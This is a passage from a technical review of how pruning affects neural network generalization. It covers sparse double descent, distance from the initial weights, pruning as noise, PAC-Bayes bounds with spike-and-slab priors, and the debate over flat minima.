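In *Pruning recurrent neural networks for improved generalization performance*, Giles and Omlin (1994) compared the two methods. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and feeds its neurons' outputs back into itself at the next step. Their networks had to decide whether a string of symbols belonged to a regular grammar, which is a set of rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. For example, two states are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of 1s. One grammar was randomly generated and had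 10 states. The other, triple parity, had 8, the number of combinations of three even-or-odd counts.

The networks were second-order, meaning that each weight belongs to a pair of neurons and an input symbol. In *Iterative pruning in second-order recurrent neural networks*, Castellano, Fanelli and Pelillo (1995) explain that each symbol then selects its own set of weights, and that such networks learn grammars more reliably than ordinary recurrent networks.

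Giles and Omlin trained each network on strings that did and did not belong to a grammar, then pruned and retrained it. This significantly improved its answers on new strings. The rules they extracted from the pruned networks were also closer to the true grammar. In further simulations, pruned networks could generalize better than networks trained with weight decay.

In a workshop paper with the same title, Omlin and Giles (1994) added a machine with 64 states and found that pruning generally improved the networks more than weight decay did. Pruning also didn't require guessing a good decay rate. According to *Improved Generalization in Recurrent Neural Networks Using the Tangent Plane Algorithm* (May, Zhou and Lee, 2014), pruned networks did better when the starting weights were close to a solution, while weight decay improved generalization when the original network was poorly trained.

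These results suggest that pruning does something that shrinking the weights does not. But they do not separate the effect of removing weights from that of the retraining that followed, and a different decay rate might have narrowed the difference. Castellano and colleagues pruned second-order networks without retraining, by removing one neuron at a time and adjusting the remaining weights to keep the outputs nearly unchanged on the training strings. On a grammar that accepts only strings of 1s, they cut a network from 12 hidden neurons to 4. The smaller network generalized only as well as the original, but the task was so easy that it left no room for improvement.

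Weight decay may also be a poor test of the theory behind the spectral-norm bound. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet with different amounts of weight decay and saw no visible improvement in the normalized margins and little effect on generalization. Penalizing the Euclidean norm of the weights does not necessarily reduce the product of the spectral norms much, which the bound depends on most.

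### How much pruning shrinks the weights

Magnitude pruning removes many weights but little of their total size. Suppose that the weights follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero. To remove the smallest 80 percent, one cuts every weight within $t=1.28$ standard deviations of zero. If $s$ is the sparsity and $\varphi$ the standard Gaussian density, the removed weights hold this share of the squared norm:

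$$s-2t\,\varphi(t)=0.8-2\times1.28\times0.1755\approx0.35.$$

The remaining 65 percent of the squared norm gives a norm of $\sqrt{0.65}\approx0.81$ times the original, so the norm falls by only 19 percent. The same calculation for other sparsities, with random pruning for comparison, gives:

| Sparsity | Squared norm removed by magnitude pruning | Fall in norm, magnitude pruning | Fall in norm, random pruning |
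|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11% |
| 50% | 7% | 4% | 29% |
| 80% | 35% | 19% | 55% |
| 90% | 56% | 34% | 68% |
| 99% | 92% | 71% | 90% |

At any given sparsity, magnitude pruning reduces the norm less than removing any other set of weights would. If a smaller norm were enough to improve generalization, random pruning should work better than magnitude pruning, but Frankle and Carbin's random subnetworks got worse as they became sparser. Defenders of the norm explanation can reply that a smaller norm helps only if the network still fits the training data with good margins, which random pruning makes harder. But at 20 percent sparsity, magnitude pruning changes the norm so little that any improvement must have another cause, unless retraining shrinks the weights further.

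Pruning barely changes the spectral-norm bound for a network whose layers are large matrices of independent random weights. The bound depends on the ratio of the product of the layers' spectral norms to the margin. Removing the smallest 80 percent of the weights in each layer lowers its spectral norm by about 19 percent as well, so over five layers the product falls to $0.81^5\approx0.35$ of its original value. The network's outputs shrink by about the same factor, and so do the margins.

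Trained weights are not independent, and removing a weight can even increase the spectral norm:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-0.9\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Magnitude pruning removes the weight of $-0.9$ first. The Frobenius norm falls from 1.95 to 1.73, but the spectral norm rises from 1.43 to 1.62. The spectral norm rises because the negative weight had been cancelling part of the output for some inputs, and the matrix stretches those inputs more without it.

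Retraining can also enlarge the surviving weights. At 80 percent sparsity, they need to grow by only 24 percent to bring the norm back to its original value. This could easily happen, since Bartlett and colleagues found that the weights kept growing throughout training. Researchers have to measure a pruned network's weights after retraining to find out whether they are smaller than the dense network's.

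### Sparse double descent

The evidence on distance from the initial weights comes mainly from *Sparse Double Descent* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2022). It reports that when networks were trained on data with many wrong labels, moderate pruning could make overfitting worse, while heavier pruning reduced it.

Their main experiments used LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network, on MNIST, and ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They randomly permuted the labels of 20, 40 or 80 percent of the training images. They then pruned iteratively, removing 20 percent of the remaining weights in each round and usually rewinding the rest to their initial values or to values from early in training. They repeated the MNIST experiments five times and the others three times, with different random seeds.

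As sparsity increased, the networks went through four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About the same as the dense network's | About the same as the dense network's |
| Critical | Still high, about to drop | Falls, then starts to recover |
| Sweet | Lower, as the network no longer fits all the wrong labels | Rises well above its low point |
| Collapsed | Drops sharply | Drops sharply |

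The pattern resembles the double descent curve of Belkin and colleagues in reverse. The dense network starts far above the interpolation threshold. Pruning shrinks it until it can barely fit every label, including the wrong ones, and test accuracy is lowest at that size. Below that size, the network cannot memorize all the wrong labels, and test accuracy recovers until too few weights remain to learn the task. The Sweet Phase generally lies above 90 percent sparsity, and reaching that level takes eleven rounds of pruning 20 percent of the remaining weights.

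Adding more wrong labels moved the Critical Phase to lower sparsity, as one would expect if a network needs more weights to memorize more noise. It also moved the Sweet Phase to higher sparsity. He and colleagues saw the same overall pattern with a VGG-16 network on CIFAR, with a much larger ResNet-101 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), and when they swapped labels only between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The pattern also appeared with magnitude, gradient-based and random pruning, and with fine-tuning, learning-rate rewinding and retraining from new random weights.

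With new random weights, the Critical and Sweet Phases occurred at lower sparsity. At some sparsities, a network with new weights was therefore already in the Sweet Phase while the "winning ticket" with the same mask was still in the Critical Phase and performed worse.

Two further results limit how widely the finding applies. Without added label noise, He and colleagues saw no clear double descent. They suggest that the dip may be too small to distinguish from random variation, or too narrow to detect by testing only a few sparsities. The dip also appears mainly in the accuracy at the end of training. The best test accuracy reached at any point during training generally rose until the early Sweet Phase, with only a slight drop in the Critical Phase, so stopping at the right time would avoid most of the harm from moderate pruning.

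The number of weights falls steadily through all four phases, but test error does not, so it is hard to explain test error with a bound that shrinks as weights are removed.

### Distance from the initial weights

He and colleagues propose that sparsity affects generalization through the "learning distance", the distance between a network's initial and final weights. Earlier studies had suggested that networks must move far from their initial weights to memorize wrong labels. If $w_j^0$ is the initial value of weight $j$ in the dense network and $w_j$ its final value, then

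$$\text{distance}^2=\sum_{\text{kept}}\left(w_j-w_j^0\right)^2+\sum_{\text{removed}}\left(w_j^0\right)^2.$$

The second sum appears because a removed weight has moved from its initial value to zero. Keeping weights close to their initial values is therefore different from keeping them small. A weight that starts at 0.10 and ends at 0.08 has moved 0.02, and pruning it increases that distance to 0.10.

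On MNIST with 20 percent label noise, distance from the initial weights peaked in the Critical Phase, where test accuracy was lowest, and fell in the Sweet Phase as accuracy recovered. The relationship was weaker on CIFAR. Distance still fell beyond the interpolation threshold while accuracy rose to its peak. But on CIFAR-100 with 20 percent noise, the network in the Critical Phase was less accurate than the dense network even though it had moved no farther from its initial weights, so distance does not explain that loss of accuracy.

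He et al. suggest that distance from the starting weights may be a flawed measure. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 changes this distance but leaves every output the same. It also leaves the product of the layers' spectral norms the same, because the two factors cancel. Batch normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs during training, makes it even easier to change the distance without changing the network's outputs.

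The formula also shows that distance depends partly on sparsity itself. As sparsity approaches 100 percent, the first sum disappears and the distance approaches the norm of the initial weights, whatever the data. If the dense network has moved farther than that, further pruning must eventually reduce the distance, even if distance has no effect on generalization. The peak on MNIST is harder to explain this way, because distance increased while the number of trainable weights fell. The peak is the most informative part of the match, but it was much less distinct on CIFAR.

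Even a close match between distance and test error would not show that a short distance causes good generalization. Memorizing wrong labels probably requires the weights to move farther, so if a network lacks the capacity to memorize them, its weights would move less and it would also make fewer test errors, without the first causing the second. One could test whether distance itself matters by keeping the mask fixed and penalizing distance during training, as researchers have done with winning tickets. He and colleagues leave a proof of the connection between distance and generalization as an open problem.

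### The re-dense test

He and colleagues also tested whether flat minima could explain sparse double descent. Comparing flatness directly is difficult because networks of different sparsity have different numbers of weights to vary. They therefore turned each sparse network back into a dense one, in three steps:

1. Train the pruned network until it converges.
2. Restore the removed weights, starting them at zero, so that the network initially gives exactly the same outputs.
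3. Train all the weights together, using the final learning rate from the sparse training.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 40 percent label noise, both training periods lasted 160 epochs (passes through the data). After restoration, the network moved away from the sparse solution and overfitted severely, even though the learning rate was only 0.001. If the sparse solution lay in a wide, flat basin of the dense network's loss, such small steps should have kept the network nearby and its test accuracy about the same.

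They then measured the training loss at points along the straight line from the sparse solution to the new one. It fell steadily, which suggests that the sparse solutions were not minima of the dense network's loss. The two-weight loss $a^2+(b-1)^2$ shows how this can happen. If the pruning mask holds $b$ at zero, the best solution is $a=0$, with a loss of 1. Once $b$ can move again, increasing it lowers the loss, and training takes $b$ to 1.

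The solutions reached after restoring the weights were also sharper than those of the original dense networks, and networks that had been sparser tended to reach sharper solutions. He et al. conclude that flatness cannot explain sparse double descent, and suggest that sparsity keeps training near the initial weights.

The test is good evidence against the idea that heavily pruned networks sit in flat minima of the dense loss, at least when many labels are wrong. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the loss around the sparse solution. A network can move far down a long, gentle slope in 160 epochs, and the sharpness was measured where the network ended up. The sparse solution could also be flat with respect to the remaining weights, since restoring the pruned weights adds directions in which the pruned network could not move.

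## The view that pruning acts as noise and leads to flat minima

Pruning during training disturbs a network, and the remaining weights must compensate for the removed ones. Adding noise during training is an old way to reduce overfitting, so pruning might help for the same reason. If so, the disturbance matters more than the number of weights that stay at zero, and pruning could improve generalization even though larger networks usually generalize better. The noise may also lead training toward a flat minimum. The re-dense test by He and colleagues is evidence against the flat-minima explanation when sparsity is high and many labels are wrong, but the main evidence for the noise explanation comes from milder pruning with correct labels.

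### Instability and test accuracy

Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, measured the disturbance by how much accuracy a network loses at the moment of pruning. If $t_{\text{pre}}$ and $t_{\text{post}}$ are its test accuracies immediately before and after weights are removed, then

$$\text{instability}=\frac{t_{\text{pre}}-t_{\text{post}}}{t_{\text{pre}}},\qquad \text{stability}=1-\text{instability}.$$

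A network that drops from 80 to 60 percent accuracy has an instability of 0.25.

"The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff in Neural Network Pruning" treats pruning as a limiting case of DropConnect, a training method that multiplies every weight at each step by a random number that is 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise. Pruning sets $q=0$ for the weights that meet the pruning rule, so its noise is permanent and usually not random. The paper measures this noise by the drop in accuracy rather than the number of zeros, because some weights matter much more than others.

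They trained two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 for 325 epochs. During training, they removed whole filters from the last four convolutional layers, which cut the number of weights by 42 percent in VGG11 and 46 percent in ResNet18. They removed the smallest filters in some runs and the largest in others, in small or large steps. For each architecture, the pruned networks ended up the same size, trained for the same number of epochs and fit the training data perfectly, so any difference in test accuracy had to come from how they were pruned.

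Less stable pruning led to higher test accuracy. Over ten runs of each configuration, the correlation between stability and final test accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Other ways of scoring the filters, which produced a wider range of stability, strengthened the correlations to −0.88 and −0.65. Removing the largest filters did the most damage at first, but those networks recovered within a few epochs and ended up more accurate. The exact correlations may be fragile, since some weakened after a graphics driver update for reasons Bartoldson and colleagues could not identify.

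### Where more instability stops helping

In a further test on ResNet18, they kept the pruning schedule but removed more weights in total, which made pruning less stable:

| Filters removed | Total pruned | Average stability | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, small steps | 46% | 99.96% | 87.65% |
| Smallest, small steps | 59% | 99.94% | 87.52% |
| Smallest, large steps | 46% | 99.47% | 87.72% |
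| Smallest, large steps | 59% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest, large steps | 46% | 98.90% | 88.03% |
| Largest, large steps | 59% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

The two best results have almost the same stability, although one came from removing the smallest filters and the other from removing the largest. Instability beyond that level lowered accuracy. The differences are small, and the results at 59 percent come from only three runs each.

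VGG11 had a similar limit. Larger pruning steps helped when removing the smallest filters or random ones, until all the pruning happened in a single step. Removing the largest filters was already very unstable, and larger steps made the results worse.

A correlation among pruned networks does not show that any of them beats the dense network. In the VGG11 experiments, the dense network reached 85.2 percent, and several pruned networks did better. But those experiments left out weight decay and data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images), partly to make any benefit from pruning easier to see. With both included, less stable pruning still did better than more stable pruning, but the pruned networks did not beat the dense network on average. With a gentler schedule, pruned ResNet18 reached 94.41 percent and the dense network 94.35 percent, a difference of six test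 images in 10,000. On CIFAR-100, the best pruned network reached 73.41 percent and the dense network 73.28 percent, a gain too small to rule out chance with three runs each. The regularizing effect of pruning may therefore largely overlap with that of weight decay and augmentation.

### Letting the removed filters return

If pruning helps by adding noise, the weights should not have to stay at zero. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues repeated the VGG11 runs that removed the largest filters, but held those filters at zero for only a limited number of training batches (one epoch had 391). The filters then trained as usual.

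Holding filters at zero for 50 batches, about an eighth of an epoch, produced nearly the same final accuracy as permanent pruning. The filters contributed to the network's accuracy after they returned, since removing them again at the end of training clearly lowered it. The benefit was similar when the filters returned with their old values instead of starting from zero. Adding Gaussian noise to the filters for 1,105 batches at a time also raised accuracy substantially.

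This is the strongest evidence for the noise explanation. The networks with returning filters ended training with as many weights as the dense network, so a lower weight count cannot explain why they did better. They also trained for the same number of epochs. However, the experiment covers only one architecture and moderate pruning, so it does not rule out a benefit from permanent removal at high sparsity, where a network may become too small to memorize wrong labels.

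### From noise to flatness

Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how flat the trained VGG11 networks were. One measure was the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The trace is the sum of the curvatures $h_{kk}$ that Optimal Brain Damage uses, one for each weight, so a large trace means a sharp minimum. They also measured how much the gradient varied between examples, and how far the weights could move in the most curved directions before the loss rose by 0.1. By every measure, less stable pruning led to flatter solutions, and flatter solutions had higher test accuracy.

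These correlations are consistent with the view that pruning noise improves generalization by leading to flatter minima, but they do not establish it. The noise could improve generalization in some other way and make the solution flatter as a side effect. The curvature measurements also used 512 test images rather than the training set, so a network that performed better on those images may have looked flatter for that reason.

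### How PAC-Bayes bounds reward flatness

PAC-Bayes bounds, which Dziugaite and Roy used for networks with noisy weights, offer a theoretical reason to expect flat minima to generalize. The distribution of weights fixed before seeing the data is called the prior, $P$, and the one after training is called the posterior, $Q$. A standard version of the bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$ at once:

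$$\text{test error}(Q)\;\le\;\text{training error}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)$ is the average of $\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$ over weights $w$ drawn from $Q$. It is zero if training changes nothing, and large if $Q$ favours weights that were very unlikely under $P$. If $Q$ always picks the same network $h$ from a finite list, the divergence is $\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}$, which is also the complexity term in Wilson's bound.

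Now let $P$ be a Gaussian centred on the initial weights $w^0$ and $Q$ a Gaussian centred on the trained weights $w$, both with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. The divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\frac{\lVert w-w^0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose training on 50,000 examples moved the weights a distance of 10. With $\sigma=0.05$, the divergence is 20,000 and the square-root term in the bound is 0.45. With $\sigma=0.1$, the divergence falls to 5,000 and the square-root term to 0.22. More noise makes this part of the bound smaller, but it may also raise the training error. Near a minimum, noise raises the average training loss by about $\tfrac12\sigma^2$ times the trace of the Hessian. At a flat minimum, one can therefore add more noise before the training error rises, which allows a smaller bound. One has to choose $\sigma$ before seeing the data, or accept a slightly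 larger bound for trying several values.

The bound is tighter when the minimum is flatter and the trained weights are closer to their initial values, so a network at a flat minimum can still have a loose bound if training moved its weights far enough. The bound applies to the network with noise added to its weights, whose error may differ from that of the network with its exact trained weights.

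### Winning tickets in sharp minima

Frankle and Carbin needed a small learning rate to find winning tickets in deeper networks. Large learning rates usually lead to flatter minima, so winning tickets might lie in relatively sharp ones. Sakamoto and Sato (2022), in *Analyzing Lottery Ticket Hypothesis from PAC-Bayesian Theory Perspective*, tested this on ResNet20 and VGG16.

They used iterative magnitude pruning with a small learning rate and ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then repeated it with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), the method introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM minimizes the highest loss found within a small radius $\rho$ of the current weights:

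$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Sakamoto and Sato applied these disturbances only to the kept weights. The table gives averages over three subnetworks:

| Network and data | Sparsity | Hessian trace, SGD | Hessian trace, SAM | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1,556 | 365 | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 1,786 | 791 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
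| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 4,010 | 2,071 | 61.2% | 62.2% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 6,340 | 758 | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 107 | 67 | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 171 | 79 | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 90% | 231 | 119 | 67.1% | 70.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 95% | 411 | 226 | 66.4% | 70.5% |

SAM found flatter minima in every case, and accuracy improved or stayed the same. But the size of the change in flatness does not predict the gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 95 percent sparsity, the trace fell by 88 percent for ResNet20 with no change in accuracy, and by 45 percent for VGG16 with a gain of 4.1 points. Sakamoto and Sato chose the radius $\rho$ that gave the best test accuracy, which slightly favours SAM. A second method, which minimizes the average loss under random noise instead of the worst loss nearby, produced similar accuracies.

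A large learning rate also led to flatter minima, but at high sparsity it gave higher training loss and lower test accuracy, and the subnetworks were no longer winning tickets. Adding SAM did not help in that case. With many wrong labels, however, larger learning rates generally gave better test accuracy. A flat minimum is therefore compatible with a winning ticket but does not guarantee one.

### Penalizing distance from the initial weights

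Sakamoto and Sato suspected that iterative pruning finds winning tickets only if the weights stay close to their initial values. They tested this by adding one of two penalties to the training loss, both restricted to the kept weights:

$$L(w)+\lambda\lVert m\odot(w-w^0)\rVert^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad L(w)+\lambda\lVert m\odot w\rVert^2.$$

The left-hand version penalizes distance from the initial weights, and the right-hand version penalizes the size of the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, where the method normally fails for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, a distance penalty of about $\lambda=2\times10^{-4}$ brought the sparse networks' accuracy close to that of the dense network. The size penalty did not. At a learning rate of 0.01, where the method normally works, a strong size penalty stopped it from finding winning tickets.

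Sakamoto and Sato changed the penalty directly, so their result is better evidence that distance matters than the correlation He and colleagues found between distance and test error. However, the penalty was active while iterative pruning was choosing the mask, so it may have worked partly by producing better masks. The result also concerns whether a sparse network can match the dense one, not whether it can do better. They did not study iterative pruning that rewinds to an early stage of training, which is the usual procedure for larger networks.

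### The spike-and-slab bound

The Gaussian prior is a poor fit for pruned networks. Setting a weight to zero adds $(w_j^0)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the divergence, so pruning more weights can make the bound larger. The posterior would also have to add noise to the removed weights, even though they stay at exactly zero in the pruned network.

Sakamoto and Sato solve both problems with a spike-and-slab distribution, which mixes a spike at zero with a spread-out Gaussian, the slab. Under the prior, each weight is exactly zero with probability $1-p$, and otherwise comes from a Gaussian centred on its initial value, with standard deviation $\sigma_P$. Here $p$ is the target keep rate. After training, the mask is known, so the posterior sets every removed weight to zero and draws every kept weight from a Gaussian centred on its trained value, with standard deviation $\sigma_Q$. If $k$ of the $D$ weights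 remain, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\sum_{\text{kept}}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma_Q}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2+(w_j-w_j^0)^2}{2\sigma_P^2}-\frac12\right]+k\ln\frac1p+(D-k)\ln\frac1{1-p}.$$

The sum in brackets measures how far the kept weights have moved and how narrow the posterior over them is. The last two terms account for the mask, which depends on the data in magnitude pruning.

The mask terms alone can be large. ResNet20 has about 270,000 weights, so 27,000 remain at 90 percent sparsity. With $p=0.1$, they come to

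$$27{,}000\times\ln 10+243{,}000\times\ln\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 62{,}170+25{,}603\approx 88{,}000\text{ nats}.$$

With 50,000 training examples, the square root in the bound is then at least $\sqrt{88{,}000/100{,}000}\approx0.94$. Even for a network with no training errors, whose kept weights never moved, the bound would guarantee an error rate no better than 94 percent, which is worse than the 90 percent from random guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10. If each kept weight also moves by a typical distance of $\sigma_P$, with $\sigma_Q=\sigma_P$, the divergence grows by 13,500 nats and the bound exceeds 100 percent.

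The mask terms contribute less to the bound at higher sparsity (0.73 at 95 percent and 0.39 at 99 percent), but the training error usually rises as pruning removes more weights.

Sakamoto and Sato used the bound to compare ResNet20 subnetworks trained with different learning rates at 90 percent sparsity, not to guarantee their accuracy. At a fixed sparsity, the mask terms are the same for every subnetwork, so they do not affect the ranking. With the spike-and-slab prior, the training error and the divergence together separated the winning tickets from subnetworks that had barely trained and from those whose learning rate was too high. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the subnetworks whose learning rate was too high had a small divergence, so the bound wrongly predicted that they would do well.

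They also interpret iterative magnitude pruning as an approximate way to lower the bound. Training reduces the training error, and pruning and rewinding then reduce the divergence. Removing any weights lowers the divergence, so it is best to remove those that training accuracy depends on least. At 90 percent sparsity, removing the smallest weights cut training accuracy by 19.8 points immediately after pruning and by 0.3 points after retraining. The drops were 88.8 and 5.7 points for random pruning, and 89.7 and 8.0 points for removing the largest weights. Greater instability therefore went with worse results at this sparsity, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues found the opposite for moderate pruning.

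### PAC-Bayes pruning

One way to reduce the mask terms is to learn the prior from part of the data. Hayou, He and Dziugaite (2021), in *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning*, do this with a separate keep probability for each weight. Their method, PAC-Bayes pruning, has three steps:

1. Train a dense network on a fraction of the training set, typically 40 to 80 percent.
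2. Choose initial keep probabilities with an ordinary pruning rule. Then use the same data to train these probabilities, the weights and the amount of noise. The result is the prior.
3. Train the weights and keep probabilities further on the whole training set to minimize a PAC-Bayes bound, which measures the training error only on the examples left out of the first two steps.

If the prior gives a 99 percent probability to the right choice for each of ResNet20's 270,000 weights, the mask adds about 2,700 nats instead of 88,000. With half of the 50,000 examples set aside for the bound, this contributes 0.23. If the prior is wrong about 1 percent of the weights, the contribution rises to 0.55, so the two parts of the data have to agree closely on the mask. In practice, the posterior can also keep the choice random for doubtful weights, which adds less to the bound than fixing every one.

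On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the bounds were within a few percentage points of the test error of networks pruned with SNIP, over a wide range of sparsity. With 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 data used for the prior and 97.5 percent of the weights pruned, the final network's error was 10 percent lower than the prior's. The bound on the final network's error was also lower than the prior's test error.

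These bounds guarantee that the pruned network's error is small, but not that it is smaller than the dense network's. Hayou and colleagues report that pruning consistently lowered the accuracy of their random networks, which also did worse than ordinary networks with fixed weights. They tested the method only on small image tasks.

They developed the method after noticing that pruned networks tolerated noise better. When they added Gaussian noise to the weights of a ResNet20, the 90 percent sparse version tended to lose less accuracy than the dense one. Part of the difference may be that the noise reaches only a tenth as many weights if the removed weights stay at zero.

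### What flatness means for a sparse network

A sparse network can be flat in one sense and sharp in another. Sakamoto and Sato list three ways to measure its flatness:

- Add noise only to the kept weights.
- Add noise to all the weights, including those at zero.
- Run the re-dense test and measure flatness where the retrained network ends up.

They argue for adding noise only to the kept weights, because this matches the spike-and-slab bound, in which removed weights stay at zero. If one adds noise to all the weights, the sparse solution may no longer be a minimum, so it is unclear what its curvature means.

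Leaving out the removed weights makes it hard to compare networks of different sparsity. No weight has negative curvature at a minimum of the loss, so leaving some out can't raise the trace. A pruned network can therefore look flatter just because it has fewer weights to count. Sakamoto and Sato's winning tickets show the opposite trend. For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, going from 90 to 95 percent sparsity halved the number of weights but raised the trace from 1,556 to 1,786, so the average curvature per kept weight more than doubled.

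*Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) offers a possible reason. Iterative magnitude pruning tends to remove weights along the flatter directions of the error surface, and the surface becomes sharper as sparsity increases. Sakamoto and Sato also cite plots in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets* (2021) in which iterative magnitude pruning ends in a sharper minimum than random pruning.

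*Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) reports that every sparse training method it compared produced networks with lower sharpness than the dense network, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. But sharpness increased with longer training, and it was still rising for the sparse networks in the longest runs. They may have looked flatter partly because they were less fully trained.

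*SAFE* (2025) explicitly searches for solutions that are both sparse and flat. It also cites earlier work that attributes the difficulty of training very sparse networks to sharper loss surfaces. If sparse networks tend to be sharp unless the training method prevents it, flatness is unlikely to be a general explanation for why pruning helps.

### Flatness changes under rescaling

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Scaling one layer of a ReLU network up and another down by the same factor changes the curvature of the loss and the distance from the initial weights, but not the outputs.

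A network with two positive weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. For a positive input $x$, it outputs $abx$. Suppose that its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$, which is zero whenever $ab=1$. At such a point, the trace of the Hessian is

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial a^2}+\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial b^2}=b^2+a^2.$$

With $a=b=1$, the trace is 2. With $a=10$ and $b=0.1$, it is 100.01, although the network computes the same function. Dinh and colleagues proved that this kind of rescaling can make the largest curvature of any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily large. They also considered defining flatness as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low, but that volume is always infinite, so every minimum would be equally flat.

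A PAC-Bayes bound remains valid after rescaling, but its value may change. If the prior is centred on $a=b=1$, the weights $a=10$ and $b=0.1$ are far from its centre and tolerate less noise in $b$, so the bound becomes larger, although the test error has not changed.

The objection matters for pruning because pruning changes the scale of the weights. According to *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2024), the same disturbance affects a network with small weights much more than one with large weights, so differences between loss plots may reflect only scale. Bartoldson and colleagues' VGG11 used batch normalization layers. Doubling the weights that feed into such a layer leaves the outputs essentially unchanged but divides the curvature along those weights by four. Some of the flatness they measured could therefore come from larger weights.

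### The debate on flatness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers responded to Dinh and colleagues with measures that do not change under this kind of rescaling. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested one of them, adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Sharpness depended more on training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared only networks with the same architecture, because a different architecture has a different loss surface. By that standard, one should not compare a pruned network's sharpness with a dense network's.

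Han, Adilova and colleagues argued in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) that flatness may be necessary for generalization after all. They used relative flatness, which combines the curvature of the last layer with the size of its weights. They studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and begins to generalize only much later. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, the solution became flatter just as generalization began. Penalizing flat solutions delayed generalization, even in image classifiers that do not normally show grokking.

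In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Opazo (2026) found a flaw in this intervention. Han and colleagues had penalized an approximation of relative flatness to save computation. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class changes this approximation but not the predictions, so networks that make identical predictions can receive different training updates. In longer experiments on CIFAR-10, interventions of this kind reversibly suppressed generalization, but the evidence that they specifically delayed it after memorization was less consistent. These findings weaken Han and colleagues' causal claim.

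In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) argue that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and found sharper minima when the rings were closer together, although every network classified all the training and test points correctly. In larger image classifiers, weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often led to both sharper minima and better generalization. In Sakamoto and Sato's experiments, SAM made the minima flatter. The two results need not conflict, because Sakamoto and Sato used the Hessian trace, while Mason-Williams and colleagues relied mainly on measures that do not change under rescaling.

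Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, measure flatness with a soft version of the Hessian's rank, which roughly counts the directions in which the loss has noticeable curvature. Under certain assumptions, including that the network's confidence matches its accuracy, this measure captures the expected generalization gap when there is enough data. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the usual account of flat minima ignores the size of the training set, and suggests that flat minima may generalize poorly when data are scarce.

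Wen, Li and Ma (2023) showed in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that whether the flattest solutions of two-layer ReLU networks generalize depends on the architecture and the data. Flatness guarantees generalization in some cases, but in others some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize. Sharpness-minimizing methods sometimes still find solutions that generalize even when such failing solutions exist, so something other than flatness must contribute to their generalization.

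Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, proved that flatness can guarantee good generalization in two-layer networks without biases. They assume Gaussian inputs, labels that depend on only a few directions in the input, and at least as many hidden neurons as examples. If the label noise is low and the network can approximate the true function well, every solution that fits the data and has nearly the smallest possible Hessian trace also has a small test loss. For ReLU networks, they also identified a class of badly generalizing solutions whose trace is at least $\sqrt n$ times the minimum, ignoring constants and logarithms, however one rescales the weights. Here $n$ is the number of examples.

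Their theorem applies only to the flattest solutions, and a solution that is flatter than another may still generalize worse. To explain the benefit of pruning with this theorem, one would have to show that pruning leads training to one of the flattest solutions. Bartoldson and colleagues found only that less stable pruning led to flatter solutions.

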